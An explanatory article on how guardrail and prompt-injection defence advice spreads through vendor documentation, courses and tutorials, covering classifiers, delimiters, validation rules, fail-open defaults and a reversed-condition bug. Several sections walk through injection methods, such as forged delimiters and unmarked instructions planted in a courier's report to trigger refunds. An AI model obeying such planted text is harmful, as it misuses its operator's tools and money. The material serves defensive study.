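# How Safety Advice for AI Applications Spreads Through Vendor Tutorials and Developer Content

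## What guardrails are and who teaches them

Guardrails are measures that developers add to software built on a large language model to stop unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers send it text, usually over the internet, and use what it returns in products such as chatbots, search tools and coding assistants. A guardrail may be a sentence in the model's instructions, a second model, a few lines of ordinary code or a person who has to approve an action.

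The companies that train models build some caution into them, but they cannot know what a particular shop or clinic wants its software to refuse, so the developers who build the application have to set those limits. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) describes these developers as often the final link in turning safety practice into working systems. Most of the material they can learn from is developer content: documentation, courses, blog tutorials, sample code, template repositories and videos. This content teaches them which guardrails to add, but it does not always include evidence that the guardrails work.

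### One request through a chatbot

An online shop might have a chatbot that can answer questions and issue refunds. This chatbot is an agent, a model that takes actions through tools such as a database, a browser or a payment system. A customer might write that a kettle arrived cracked, attach the courier's damage report and ask for a refund.

Before a message reaches the model, ordinary code can reject it if it is too long or contains a forbidden term. An input classifier, which is a second and usually smaller model, may then score the message for abuse, irrelevance or signs of manipulation. If the score passes a threshold, the application drops the message or sends it to a person.

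The application then assembles the text for the main model. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, which accompany every request. The developer may have told the bot to discuss only orders, never to offer more than the purchase price, and to treat attachments as information, not instructions. The customer's message and the courier's report come next. Many developers use delimiters, such as triple quotes or a pair of tags, to separate such untrusted text from the instructions.

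The model answers with a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a request to refund 40 pounds on an order. No money moves until the application's own code carries out the call, and the developer can put a validation rule in front of it. The rule might check that the order exists, that it belongs to the logged-in customer, and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. An approval step holds the call until a member of staff agrees. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which also uses a refund flow as an example, recommends human oversight for large refunds, cancelled orders and payments.

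Permissions set the outer limit on what the bot can do. The shop can give it a credential that allows only refunds to the original card, so the payment system rejects any other request. A sandbox similarly limits agents that run code or open files. It is a closed environment from which a program cannot reach the rest of the machine or the network.

The result of the refund call goes back to the model as more text, and some developers also screen that text with a classifier. An output classifier can check the draft reply for content such as another customer's address before the shop sends it.

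### Prompt injection

The courier's report is a weak point in this chain because someone other than the shop or the customer wrote it, and it may contain a passage meant for the model rather than a human reader. If the model acts on that passage, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls an injection "indirect" when the text arrives in a document, web page, email or tool result, as it does here, and direct when the user types it. The survey distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. The two overlap, but injection also covers stolen data and misused tools.

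In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C worries that web developers may find prompt injection familiar because it resembles SQL injection. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries solved this by giving the database the command and the data separately, so that it can never run the data. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), regardless of who wrote the earlier ones. Training and markers can help the model distinguish instructions from data, but nothing enforces that distinction.

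David C thinks the vulnerability may well never be fully fixed, and treats the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with little authority can trick into using its own greater authority. For example, an outsider who cannot issue refunds from the shop's account might trick the bot into issuing one. David C therefore advises limiting the damage. One simple way, which the post takes from an online exchange between two developers, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

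### What the model must obey and what the software enforces

The guardrails in the shop differ most in what has to go right for them to work.

| Guardrail | Works only if | Who or what has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Wording in the system prompt | the model follows it | the model |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | the model treats the marked text as data | the model |
| Input or output classifier | a second model scores the text correctly | software, acting on a model's score |
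| Validation rule in code | the developer foresaw the case | software |
| Approval step | the reviewer looks before agreeing | a person |
| Permission or sandbox | the developer granted no more than the task needs | software |

Addy Osmani's *Lesson 10*, part of a course on agents, illustrates the software end with a one-line rule that denies any transaction when the balance is below zero. The rule gives the same answer every time, while the same instruction in a system prompt only makes the right answer likely, and an attacker can exploit the cases where the model gets it wrong. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang accordingly describe prompt-level and model-level controls as statistical, and prefer deterministic ones wherever a developer can express the requirement outside the model. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a framework for measuring such attacks, notes that a boundary in an agent often exists only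 as prose in a prompt, where it would normally be an access rule or a set of capabilities.

Software can enforce a very simple control regardless of the model's output. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an agent that copies customer records from one business system to another. The developer lets the agent connect only to those two systems' domains. An injected instruction may well cause the model to try to send the records elsewhere, but the network restriction blocks the connection.

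A measure that runs in ordinary code can still be weak. A blocklist of suspicious phrases is deterministic, but David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. The refund limit holds up better because it constrains an amount of money, which an attacker has few ways to disguise. Classifiers fall between the two groups because the application enforces the verdict without consulting the main model, but the verdict is itself a model's fallible prediction about language.

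Enforcement has its own drawbacks and gaps. No validation rule can check whether the kettle was really cracked or whether the reply was courteous. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that converts written instructions into policies outside the model's reach, and reports that friction was a critical challenge in field testing because rules strict enough to constrain the agent could also keep it from being useful. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 had overlapping routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. If the shop's bot can also reach the payment system through a second tool, the refund limit has to apply to that tool too.

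### Who produces the teaching

Model companies teach developers to use their own models. OpenAI, for example, lists a guide to building guardrails for agents beside its quick-start pages. Guardrail vendors and cloud providers document their own products. Agentic Software Engineering's *Guardrails*, an independent tutorial page, lists offerings from NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft's Azure, OpenAI and OpenGuardrails. Course providers teach the subject in lessons. Independent writers publish tutorials, sample code and templates, and some are very sceptical. *Guardrails* tells readers not to rely on AI guardrails at all and to put their own security checks before and after each model call.

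These producers have different reasons to write. Vendors sell the safety measures they explain, and model companies gain when building on their models looks manageable. These incentives don't make the advice wrong, but David C warns developers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

The groups also borrow from one another. AI Singapore's *Hands-On with Agents SDK* (2025), a tutorial on a training body's website, covers the input and output guardrails in OpenAI's development kit, so learners there learn about a model company's design from a third party. Advice also appears in code and in instruction files, which are text files in a repository, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, used to direct a coding agent's behavior.

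According to David C, many but not all developer courses on building AI systems include a module on prompt injection. François and colleagues describe a young field of safety tools with much duplication, in which tools often do not work with one another. These problems most affect developers who use open models, since most closed models that companies serve over the internet come with some safety filters.

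### Folklore and tested practice

Folklore is a practice that people pass on without the evidence for it. The practice may still be sound. For example, David C cites work by Microsoft in which marking data as separate from instructions made injection harder. But a developer who copies triple quotes from a tutorial that mentions no test is still following folklore, and has no way of knowing how much protection the quotes give or against which attackers.

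A tested practice would start by stating who the attacker is, what they control and what they want. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a study of classifiers that detect prompt injection, Liu (2026) assumes an attacker who controls part of the data a tool returns but cannot alter the user's request, the agent or the detector. Liu also separates attacks that trigger an action, such as a payment, from attacks that give the agent an unrelated task or distort its answer. A defense can work well against one of these and miss another.

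Then come two rates:

- detection rate = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks
- false-alarm rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs

Some researchers report the miss rate instead of the detection rate, as *PVDetector* (2026) does under the name false negative rate; the two add up to one. Either rate is nearly meaningless without the false-alarm rate, since a classifier that flags everything detects every attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a detector with a detection rate of 99.8% and a false-alarm rate of 82.4%. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold for flagging an input. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent customers, so a useful report gives the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate.

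The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on traffic. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, of which ten are attacks, and its classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will catch nine attacks and flag about 100 harmless messages, or about eleven for each attack caught. False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because one task may involve many tool results and a single false alarm can halt it. If each result has an independent chance *f* of a false alarm, a task with *n* results stops with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a 1% false-alarm rate and twenty results, that probability is about 18%.

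The choice of attacks in a test matters as much as the arithmetic. A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that read web pages, includes an adaptive version that starts with an attack already on the page and, if it fails, revises it based on the agent's response. Real attackers can do the same, so Liu, who used only static attacks, treats the detection figures as upper bounds.

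Last, somebody has to check the safety measure in the application where it will run, because its performance can vary widely between settings. In one of Liu's examples, a detector gave its highest attack score to a harmless message confirming a password change. Blocking that message would have kept the user from completing the task. The same detector caught 95% of attacks on one public benchmark and 2% on another, at the same false-alarm rate.

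Rates suit classifiers best. For wording in a prompt, the natural test is to compare how often attacks succeed with and without it. For a validation rule or a permission, Dai and colleagues recommend a test that fails if someone removes the control. The shop's test would submit a refund request above the purchase price and pass only if the request was refused, so it would fail if a later edit deleted the limit.

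### What public code can show

Researchers often use repository mining to find out which practices developers adopt. They analyse large numbers of public code repositories, mostly on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They can see a delimiter in a prompt template, a guardrail library, a test or an instruction file, and often when it was first added.

Dai and colleagues read the documentation, code, settings and tests of 157 projects, but could not tell from these whether a guardrail works. They counted a sandbox setting as the presence of a mechanism and did not claim that it prevents failures in use. Their method may also miss hosted services, controls on the model provider's side and settings that a company applies only when it deploys the software.

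Most commercial work isn't publicly visible. It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* cites GitHub's own figures showing that 63% of its repositories are public, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones. The code for a real shop's refund bot would probably be in a private repository. Public repositories have also long varied in purpose and activity. When GitHub held little more than 10 million repositories, *The promises and perils of mining GitHub* found that most projects were personal and inactive.

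Counts can also mislead when many repositories share a template. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), on a standard for connecting models to tools, traced 1,649 repositories, 4.9% of its collection, to 67 accounts. Some of the repositories looked as if they came from a template, and the researchers found no principled reason to exclude them. A practice in that template would appear hundreds of times because of one decision.

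A pattern in the code also doesn't prove that a person chose it. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that agents now start 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) on GitHub. A delimiter that enters a project this way may reflect a coding agent's habits, and the project's owner may never have opened a tutorial on the subject.

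## What documentation and tutorials teach

A typical guardrail lesson gives a developer a second model that checks each request and a few lines of code that stop the application if that model flags the request. The examples compared here were hand-picked, so they show what such lessons contain but not how common each feature is.

OpenAI publishes two of the guides, *Guardrails and human review* on its main developer site and the guardrails page for the JavaScript version of its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* is for developers who build on its Claude models. The independent lesson in the table, from the course site Claude Code Expert, has the reader build checks in ordinary code. This section also discusses other tutorials and product pages. The selection leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as two open-source toolkits,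 NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI.

| Material | Pattern taught | What the sample does | Caveats, and where they stand | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer guide, input check | A second model screens requests | Stops a support agent from doing maths homework | After the code: the check covers only the first agent in a chain | One request to block, none to let through |
| OpenAI's developer guide, approval | A pause before a risky action | Pauses before cancelling an order, then approves the action itself | After the code: the application has to approve or reject | One cancellation, no rejection |
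| OpenAI's Agents SDK guide | Checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls | Homework checks, plus a search for secret keys in a tool's text | Before the code: tools may run before the verdict arrives | One request to block for each homework check, none for the tool check |
| Anthropic's guidance | Screening, prompt wording, marking of outside text, narrow permissions | Offers prompts and output formats, not a complete program | Few, inside individual tips | Tells developers to attack their own agent, without a method |
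| Claude Code Expert's lesson | Checks in ordinary code around tools and replies | Rejects file writes outside one folder and redacts personal details | Beside the steps: the model's judgement can fail | Allowed and forbidden file paths, then adversarial inputs |

### A homework check, step by step

The short input check in OpenAI's developer guide stops people from using a customer-support agent for help with their maths homework.

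1. The developer defines a checking agent with a one-line instruction to detect requests for maths homework help. It has to return a true-or-false verdict and its reasoning.
2. The developer attaches this check to the support agent, with a setting that makes the support agent wait for the verdict.
3. When a request arrives, the code sends it to the checking agent.
4. If the verdict is true, the code triggers a "tripwire", an error that ends the run before the support agent starts. The sample catches the error and prints a message that the guardrail blocked the request.
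5. If the verdict is false, the support agent answers as usual.

OpenAI's sample tests the check on one request, to solve 2x + 3 = 11. If the check misses it, the support agent solves the equation and the sample prints nothing. The sample includes no harmless request, so a check that blocked every customer would pass. A shopper who asks what a £40 kettle costs with 15% off is also asking for help with a sum, and the sample doesn't show how the checking agent would treat them.

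The sample's TypeScript and Python versions handle a missing verdict differently. The TypeScript code triggers the tripwire only when the verdict equals true, so if the checking agent returns nothing, the request goes through. The Python code tries to read a verdict from the empty result, which raises an error and stops the program. Engineers call the first behaviour failing open and the second failing closed. OpenAI doesn't mention the difference beside the code, but later in the guide it tells developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable.

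The check looks only for maths homework, so abusive messages and requests for poems still reach the support agent. It doesn't inspect the agent's reply or its use of tools. Wording that misleads the support agent may also mislead the checking agent.

Larger applications have another gap, because the kit runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the shop's front-desk agent passes a customer to a refunds agent, an input guardrail on the refunds agent never runs. OpenAI explains this after both of its code samples and recommends putting the validation next to the tool that has the side effect, which in the shop would be the refund call. The advice is sound, but a developer who copies the first sample and stops reading will miss it.

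OpenAI's sample code for approvals doesn't include a person or policy to make the decision. When the agent receives a request to cancel order 123, the run pauses as it should. The code then prints the name of the pending action, approves it and resumes the run. This shows how pausing and resuming work, which is presumably the sample's only purpose. The guide explains that a person or a policy should decide, and that the application can store a paused run until they do. But if a developer pastes the sample into a product unchanged, the product will automatically approve every action that pauses for approval.

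### When the check runs

By default, the kit starts an input guardrail and the main agent together, which saves the user some time. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the check flags a problem. In the shop example, the agent could issue the refund before the check finishes. Both versions of the homework check turn this default off with one setting. A developer who writes a new guardrail and forgets the setting gets the faster, riskier mode.

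Some tutorials describe the safer mode, in which the agent waits for the input check, as if it were the only one. Team400 (2026), a consultancy that builds agents, tells readers that an input guardrail runs before the main agent starts processing. Panaversity's course on the same kit says "Your agent never sees the malicious input." CodeSignal's *Protecting Agents with Input Guardrails* says input guardrails ensure that only safe, appropriate and policy-compliant inputs reach the agent. In the default mode, the agent receives the input at the same time as the check. Even when the agent waits, Panaversity's and CodeSignal's claims hold only if the checker never misses an attack.

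Tool guardrails in OpenAI's kit cover functions that the developer has written, but not the built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files or operating a computer, which are some of the most powerful tools an agent can have. The sample tool check rejects a call if its "text" field contains the characters that begin an OpenAI secret key. The sample tool has no other field, but a developer who attached the same check to a tool with a "message" field instead would get no protection and no warning. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, a Japanese version of the page, adds that tool guardrails also don't apply when one agent hands a conversation to another, and puts the limits on input and output checks near the top.

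### A reversed condition

The homework check on the Agents SDK page mistakenly triggers the tripwire when a request is *not* homework, instead of when it is. A support agent with this guardrail would solve equations but reject questions about orders. The Japanese version has the same error. OpenAI may since have corrected both pages, and its developer guide has the correct condition.

A more accurate checking model would not help here, since the application would reverse even a perfect verdict. Running the sample once should reveal the problem, because its test request is the same equation and the code prints "this is unexpected" when the guardrail lets it through. A developer who only reads the code could easily miss the one-word error.

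The reversed line would be right in a tutoring application. Splunk's documentation for its agent-monitoring product sets one up, with a guardrail that accepts only homework questions. Someone may have copied the condition from a tutoring example into the support desk, though nothing in either guide confirms it. The homework theme has spread to Analytics Vidhya's *Guardrails in OpenAI Agent SDK* (2025), which uses the same equation for an educational assistant that should explain concepts without solving exercises. Its instructions to the checker are much more detailed than OpenAI's, covering students who disguise homework as practice and listing what to allow as well as what to block.

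### Ready-made checks

Developers can also install ready-made guardrails. OpenAI offers a separate library, also called Guardrails, that replaces the ordinary code for calling its models and runs a chosen set of checks on every call. OpenAI describes the library as a "drop-in replacement" and "production ready", and provides a wizard that writes the configuration. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* documents a similar layer in the data company's tool for building agents. The layer sits between the workflow and the model, where it can check for prompt injection, forbidden keywords, personal information or off-limits topics, and can block a request or mask sensitive details. Developers can add their own checks in Python. Like OpenAI's library, it appeals to developers because they can keep their existing agents as they are.

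This convenience makes the default settings more important, since a developer who adds protection in a few lines may never read about them. According to its documentation, OpenAI's library by default treats a check that fails to run as having found no violation, and the application carries on. OpenAI calls this mode "fail-safe". The stricter mode, "fail-secure", raises an error instead. The terms match those for electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut and a fail-secure one stays shut. One argument for the default is that a fault in one check could otherwise take a shop's chatbot offline for every customer. The stricter mode seems better for a bot that can issue refunds, but its developer has to know the option exists.

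### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic treats direct attacks by users separately from indirect ones that arrive in outside text.

Anthropic suggests guarding against hostile users with an input classifier that runs on a small, cheap model. The sample prompt has the model decide whether the content refers to harmful, illegal or explicit activities, and a fixed output format limits the answer to true or false. Applied literally, this test would flag an honest complaint about a stolen parcel, because theft is illegal. Anthropic doesn't suggest measuring how often this happens. It also recommends filters for known attack patterns, a system prompt that sets out the company's values and a stock refusal, and warnings or bans for users who keep trying.

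The advice on outside text is more specific. Developers should deliver such text only as the result of a tool call, because Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions that appear there. They should label the text's source and state in the system prompt that the text can never override the user's request. They should also encode it in JSON, a standard format for structured data. This is safer than using plain delimiters because it prevents an attacker from closing a quotation mark or tag early to make their instructions appear to be outside the marked text.

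A language model can act on a sentence even when it is inside a JSON string, so Anthropic slightly overstates the protection when it writes that JSON encoding makes it "unambiguous that this is data, not a directive". The claim is true for an ordinary program that reads JSON.

Other parts of the guidance depend less on the model's behavior. Anthropic recommends keeping secrets away from the model unless it needs them, running tools in a sandbox, and granting narrow permissions. It also describes how to screen tool results. The application runs the tool, sends the raw result to a small classifier, and passes the result to the main model only if the classifier finds no prompt injection. Ordinary code controls the order of these steps, so the main model can't skip the screen.

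The last example on the page, a financial-advice bot that Anthropic presents as "enterprise-grade", lacks that advantage. Its system prompt tells the bot to call a screening tool as its first step. The screen runs only if the bot calls it, so a user who gets the bot to ignore its instructions may also avoid the screen. A developer could fix this by moving the call into the application, as Anthropic does earlier on the page.

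The guidance is also worded more confidently than Anthropic's research. It opens by calling Claude "inherently resilient" to these attacks and ends by promising a "robust defense". An earlier version, *Mitigating jailbreaks & prompt injections*, cited a 2023 *New York Times* report for the claim that Claude was far more resistant than other major models. A later version kept the claim without the citation, and the current page drops the comparison. When Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers, a set of models that screen for jailbreaks, it wrote that to its knowledge no fully robust deep-learning model was in production. Developers who read the documentation would benefit from that caveat but are less likely to see it on a research page.

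Anthropic tells developers to test an agent before release with documents, emails and tool results that contain prompt injection attempts, and to confirm that Claude ignores the attempts or another safeguard catches them. This is the right kind of test, but developers still have to work out where to get the attempts, how many to use and how many failures to accept.

### Independent lessons and fuller tests

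The independent lessons vary widely. mejba.me's *Guardrails, Safety, and Responsible AI* is the last of 28 lessons in a course on building agents, in a chapter on putting them into production. Its sample code rejects any message that is longer than 10,000 characters or matches one of four patterns. The length limit takes little compute and is predictable. The patterns, like any blocklist, miss attacks that aren't on the list, and they also reject harmless messages. One pattern is just the phrase "system prompt", so the code would reject a customer's message asking what a system prompt is.

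Claude Code Expert gives a reason for each step and tells readers what they should see if it works. The first check is a wrapper around a file-writing tool, which should accept a write to a sandbox folder and reject writes to system or home folders. Readers then build a filter that redacts email addresses, phone numbers and US social security numbers from the model's replies. Finally, they attack the whole setup with injections and with file paths that lead outside the permitted folder. Because the lesson tests an allowed case as well as forbidden ones, a reader would notice if the wrapper blocked everything.

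OpenAI teaches fuller testing in a cookbook entry on governing agents, a larger project that builds an assistant for a private equity firm. The developer runs attack inputs and ordinary questions through the same sequence of checks and uses the results to tune the guardrails. Having both kinds of input lets the developer estimate a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. However, someone who only wants to add a guardrail to an existing agent will probably start with the shorter guide.

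### How writers produce and check documentation

Two related studies led by researchers at McGill University examine how technical writers produce documentation. Both help explain how a reversed condition or an unqualified promise might remain in published documentation, though neither is about AI safety guides.

Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Set of Eyes*, interviewed 31 experienced technical writers and identified five stages of review. The writer checks the draft, often by running the code. Developers check it for technical accuracy, and fellow writers check its language and structure. Sometimes a person who did not work on the draft follows the instructions from start to finish, which the researchers call play testing. After publication, user complaints may prompt corrections. Twenty-eight participants described a technical review, but only 13 mentioned play testing.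 These counts are rough because the researchers did not ask earlier participants about stages they identified later. One writer said play testing occurs mainly for tutorials and is rare for other documentation.

Anyone who ran the reversed homework check at one of these stages would have seen the wrong message, but a weak guardrail is harder to catch. The writers judged documentation by seven qualities: accuracy, completeness, language, structure, consistency, findability and usability. Accuracy here means that the instructions work and the software behaves as described. A guardrail sample could score well on all seven and still miss most attacks, because none of these qualities measures how much protection the reader gets.

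Reviews can also be cursory. Seventeen participants said their reviewers put other work first, and the writers had no authority to insist. One described colleagues who approved documents they had barely read, and another called their own review of a senior writer's work "more like a rubber stamp". A third recalled having a week to write an 86-page guide. Reader feedback does little to make up for this, as 17 participants said users gave them no clear sign of whether a document was any good. Feedback on guardrails is probably weaker still, because a developer whose check misses an attack may not notice, let alone trace the failure to a tutorial.

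These accounts come only from writers, most of them at companies with dedicated documentation staff. Someone who writes a blog tutorial alone may have no reviewer.

Language models have changed how people write tutorials. In *Look Before You Prompt, and After*, Bhat, Bui and Guo (2026) returned to 17 of the same interviews, with writers who used language models to create instructional material. The writers put tutorials together from many model responses, supplied source documents and style guides, and corrected the results. They said they checked claims against official documentation and ran code examples, and one said that the time saved in drafting went into verification.

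The researchers then watched 11 technical writers and five software developers do a similar job, writing a short Python tutorial on extracting dates from text. Each participant had 15 minutes to write it with their normal tools and another 15 to write it with dBlocks, an editor the researchers built that can run code beside the text.

Using their normal tools, 14 participants wrote tutorials that contained code. Three verified that the code worked, one tried but spent the session setting up the software, and ten never ran it. With dBlocks, 15 of the 16 ran their code. Since the same people used both, the inconvenience of switching between programs probably explains much of the difference. While using dBlocks, four participants found and fixed errors that they might otherwise have left in their tutorials.

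A fifteen-minute study session doesn't reproduce normal working conditions, and professional tutorials usually go through review after they are written. But real writers also work under time pressure, and the gap between the interviews and the observed behaviour is large. Participants reported more confidence in what they had written with dBlocks, although nobody independently assessed the tutorials. The researchers noticed that writers seemed to extend their confidence in tested code to the untested prose around it. Running the code in a guardrail tutorial is not a sufficient test, because a sample can run without errors and still let most attacks through.

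### API keys, a practice that documentation carries well

Some protective advice is easier to teach, such as keeping API keys out of source code. An API key is a secret code that identifies a developer to a model provider and lets the provider charge for each request. If a developer publishes source code that contains the key, anyone who finds it can make requests that the developer has to pay for. The usual remedy is to keep the key in an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

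*Rising Fast, Prone to Risk*, by Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues, examines 89 open-source applications that depend on language models, each with more than 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) on GitHub. Of the 79 that rely on API keys, 55 (about 70%) have documentation that explicitly encourages users to store the keys as environment variables. The researchers write "only 55", which is fair given how little effort the advice takes, but most of these projects do pass on a sound practice.

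The study counted instructions but did not observe whether users followed them. Not every project handled its other secrets as carefully. ChatGPT Web Share, a tool for sharing one ChatGPT account among several people, included a configuration template with a hard-coded database username and password.

This advice may spread well partly because its benefit is easy to see. Readers can check whether the key is in the code without needing a collection of attacks or a detection rate. The protection also doesn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. However, while an environment variable keeps a key out of published code, an agent that can run commands on the same machine may still be able to read it.

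## How the advice to use delimiters spread

Delimiters are harder to check than API keys, because nobody can tell by reading a prompt whether its delimiters will stop an attack. Teachers have recommended delimiters as a defense against prompt injection since at least spring 2023, when OpenAI helped make a course that included this advice.

### The 2023 course

*ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers* is a 90-minute video course from OpenAI and the education company DeepLearning.AI, taught by Isa Fulford of OpenAI and Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder. In *New course — ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, a letter from the week after the launch, Ng called it his fastest-growing course.

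Fulford's lesson on guidelines for prompting covers prompt injection only briefly, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection* (2023). Fulford calls delimiters "a helpful technique to try and avoid prompt injections" and gives one example, a prompt to summarise the text between triple backticks. That text includes an instruction to write a poem instead. Fulford explains that because of the delimiters, the model "kind of knows" to summarise this instruction and not follow it.

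The wording is modest, but the passage Willison quotes includes no example of the technique failing and no figure for how often it works. The sample prompt also contains no direction to ignore instructions between the markers.

### Willison's objection

Willison replied on 11 May 2023, praising most of the course but calling its treatment of prompt injection "very misleading". Willison ran the example on OpenAI's testing page and agreed that it appeared to work, because the model described the planted instruction instead of writing a poem. Two other hostile texts then made it write one. The first contained a copy of the markers, which made part of the text seem to lie outside them. Willison pointed out that a developer could prevent this by deleting the markers from incoming text or by generating random ones for each request. The second text contained no markers, so neither fix would have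 helped.

Willison explained, as David C later would, that instructions and data reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. The backticks become tokens too, so they can influence the model but can't stop it from acting on the text between them.

Two attacks are not enough to support Willison's claim that the technique "doesn't work". They show that delimiters can fail, but the course never guaranteed otherwise, and neither the attacks nor the course's one successful example shows how often delimiters help. Willison's stronger point was that developers had reason to trust a solution from the company that made the model. To Willison's knowledge, OpenAI had never before published a proposed solution to prompt injection.

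### Repairs and forum answers

By June 2023 the same partners had a second course, on building systems with the ChatGPT API, and its lesson on delimiters was more careful. The sample code deletes any delimiters in the user's message before adding its own. It also repeats the developer's instruction next to the message and uses a separate prompt to have a model check whether the user is attempting an injection. According to the lesson, the repeated instruction is probably unnecessary with GPT-4 and later models. It is unknown whether Willison's post led to any of these changes.

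Learners on DeepLearning.AI's forum found the first lesson's weakness for themselves. In the thread *Prompt injections in Guidelines*, one of them quoted the advice and showed that a text containing its own backticks could get around it. Others proposed deleting the backticks or changing the marker with every prompt. One reply, similar to Willison's explanation, said that the model interprets every character, so punctuation can't work as a categorical setting. Another learner had added an instruction to the end of the text without any markers, and the model obeyed it, so deleting or randomising markers would not have solved that learner's problem.

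A learner in *Questions related to the "Guidelines" lesson* noticed that the model ignored a planted instruction that conflicted with the summary but followed one that asked for something extra. This difference matters because the course's example uses a conflicting instruction. In the shop from the first section, a courier's report that asked for an additional refund would be closer to the kind the model followed. Someone replied on the forum that delimiters help but are "not fool-proof" if the user knows them, and included a line of code for removing them.

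Other answers were more reassuring. One reply in *How to prevent prompt injection in chatbot example* was "Yeah delimiters should still help", with a link to an article on further measures. In *How to deal with prompt injection*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer recommended triple quotes and a statement that the text inside them is only input. The developer compared this to the libraries that protect databases from SQL injection, the analogy David C warns against. Someone else in the thread preferred a classifier trained to detect injections.

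### From the course to the tutorials of 2026

Josep Ferrer certainly took the advice from the course for his June 2023 KDnuggets article, *The Art of Prompt Engineering*, which summarises the first lessons and credits them for every example. He makes a firmer claim than the course, which offered a technique to "try and avoid" injections. Ferrer writes that delimiters "will help you avoid unwanted prompt injection behavior". The article came out after Willison's post but doesn't mention the objection.

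The blog post *Evaluating Moderation Inputs for Large Language Models* (2023), from the same month, closely follows the second course, giving the same two strategies in the same order and using the same example, an assistant that must answer in Italian. In October 2024, Schulhoff wrote in *XML Tagging*, a one-minute read in the Learn Prompting guide, that tags around user input "can be a very robust defense when executed properly". Proper execution includes escaping, or rewriting special characters so that a user can't type a working tag.

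Four examples from 2026 show how differently writers now present the measure. They are too few to show which version is most common.

*Separating Data from Instructions*, a chapter of an online course on Claude that was available in April, makes the boldest claim. It states without caveat that explicit delimiters solve both accidental confusion and deliberate injection, and that XML tags block attacks. Its code puts a customer's review between tags without removing any tags the customer may have typed, and its prompt doesn't tell the model to ignore instructions in the review. The chapter is less careful on both points than the second course was three years earlier.

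Anhaia, in *Delimiters as Defense*, a tutorial available in June, does much better. The sample code removes forged tags, escapes the remaining angle brackets and tells the model never to follow instructions between the tags. Anhaia writes that delimiters raise the cost of an attack without ending it, and adds four further layers:

- keep secrets out of the model's reach
- check the model's output
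- put the developer's rules and the untrusted text in separate messages
- place an ordinary code check in front of actions such as refunds

The sample joins the rules and the untrusted text into one string, against Anhaia's own advice. It also prints the finished prompt as evidence that the hostile text is "contained", but never sends that prompt to a model. The printout therefore shows that the tag-removing code works, but not whether a model would obey the hostile text.

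An exercise from AlgoMonster, also available in June, pairs tags with an output check that blocks any reply containing a secret key. The check is ordinary code, so it can stop that particular leak even when the tags fail. In August, Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* told developers that plain symbols such as triple quotes are not a security best practice, and recommended a long random sequence that an attacker can't guess. Willison and the forum learners had discussed the same fix in 2023. It has the same limit now, because an attacker who doesn't use markers doesn't need to guess the sequence.

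The advice has clearly persisted for three years, and some of the resemblances are close. The Claude chapter opens with a text to be summarized that contains a request for a poem, as the 2023 course did. The course explained that the model "kind of knows" what the markers mean. The Claude chapter and AlgoMonster's exercise give similar explanations without the "kind of". The chapter says "Claude knows" that tagged text is data, and the exercise says the tags are there "so the LLM knows".

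The later writers did not necessarily learn the idea from Fulford and Ng. In May 2023, Willison was already calling delimiters one of the most common flawed remedies, so the advice was circulating by then. Anhaia cites Anthropic's guidance on XML tags, which is another possible source. Programmers also put quotation marks around data every day and could easily have thought of the idea themselves. Only Ferrer's article names the course as its source, though the Italian example is strong evidence that the other post of June 2023 also drew on it.

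### Training models to respect the boundary

The same advice can also become better or worse as models change. In 2023 a delimiter was mostly a hint that the text inside it was data rather than instructions. OpenAI later wrote this distinction into its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the first version, which says models must treat instructions inside quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information by default. The Model Spec also ranks instructions by who gave them, with the platform first, then the developer, the user and the tools.

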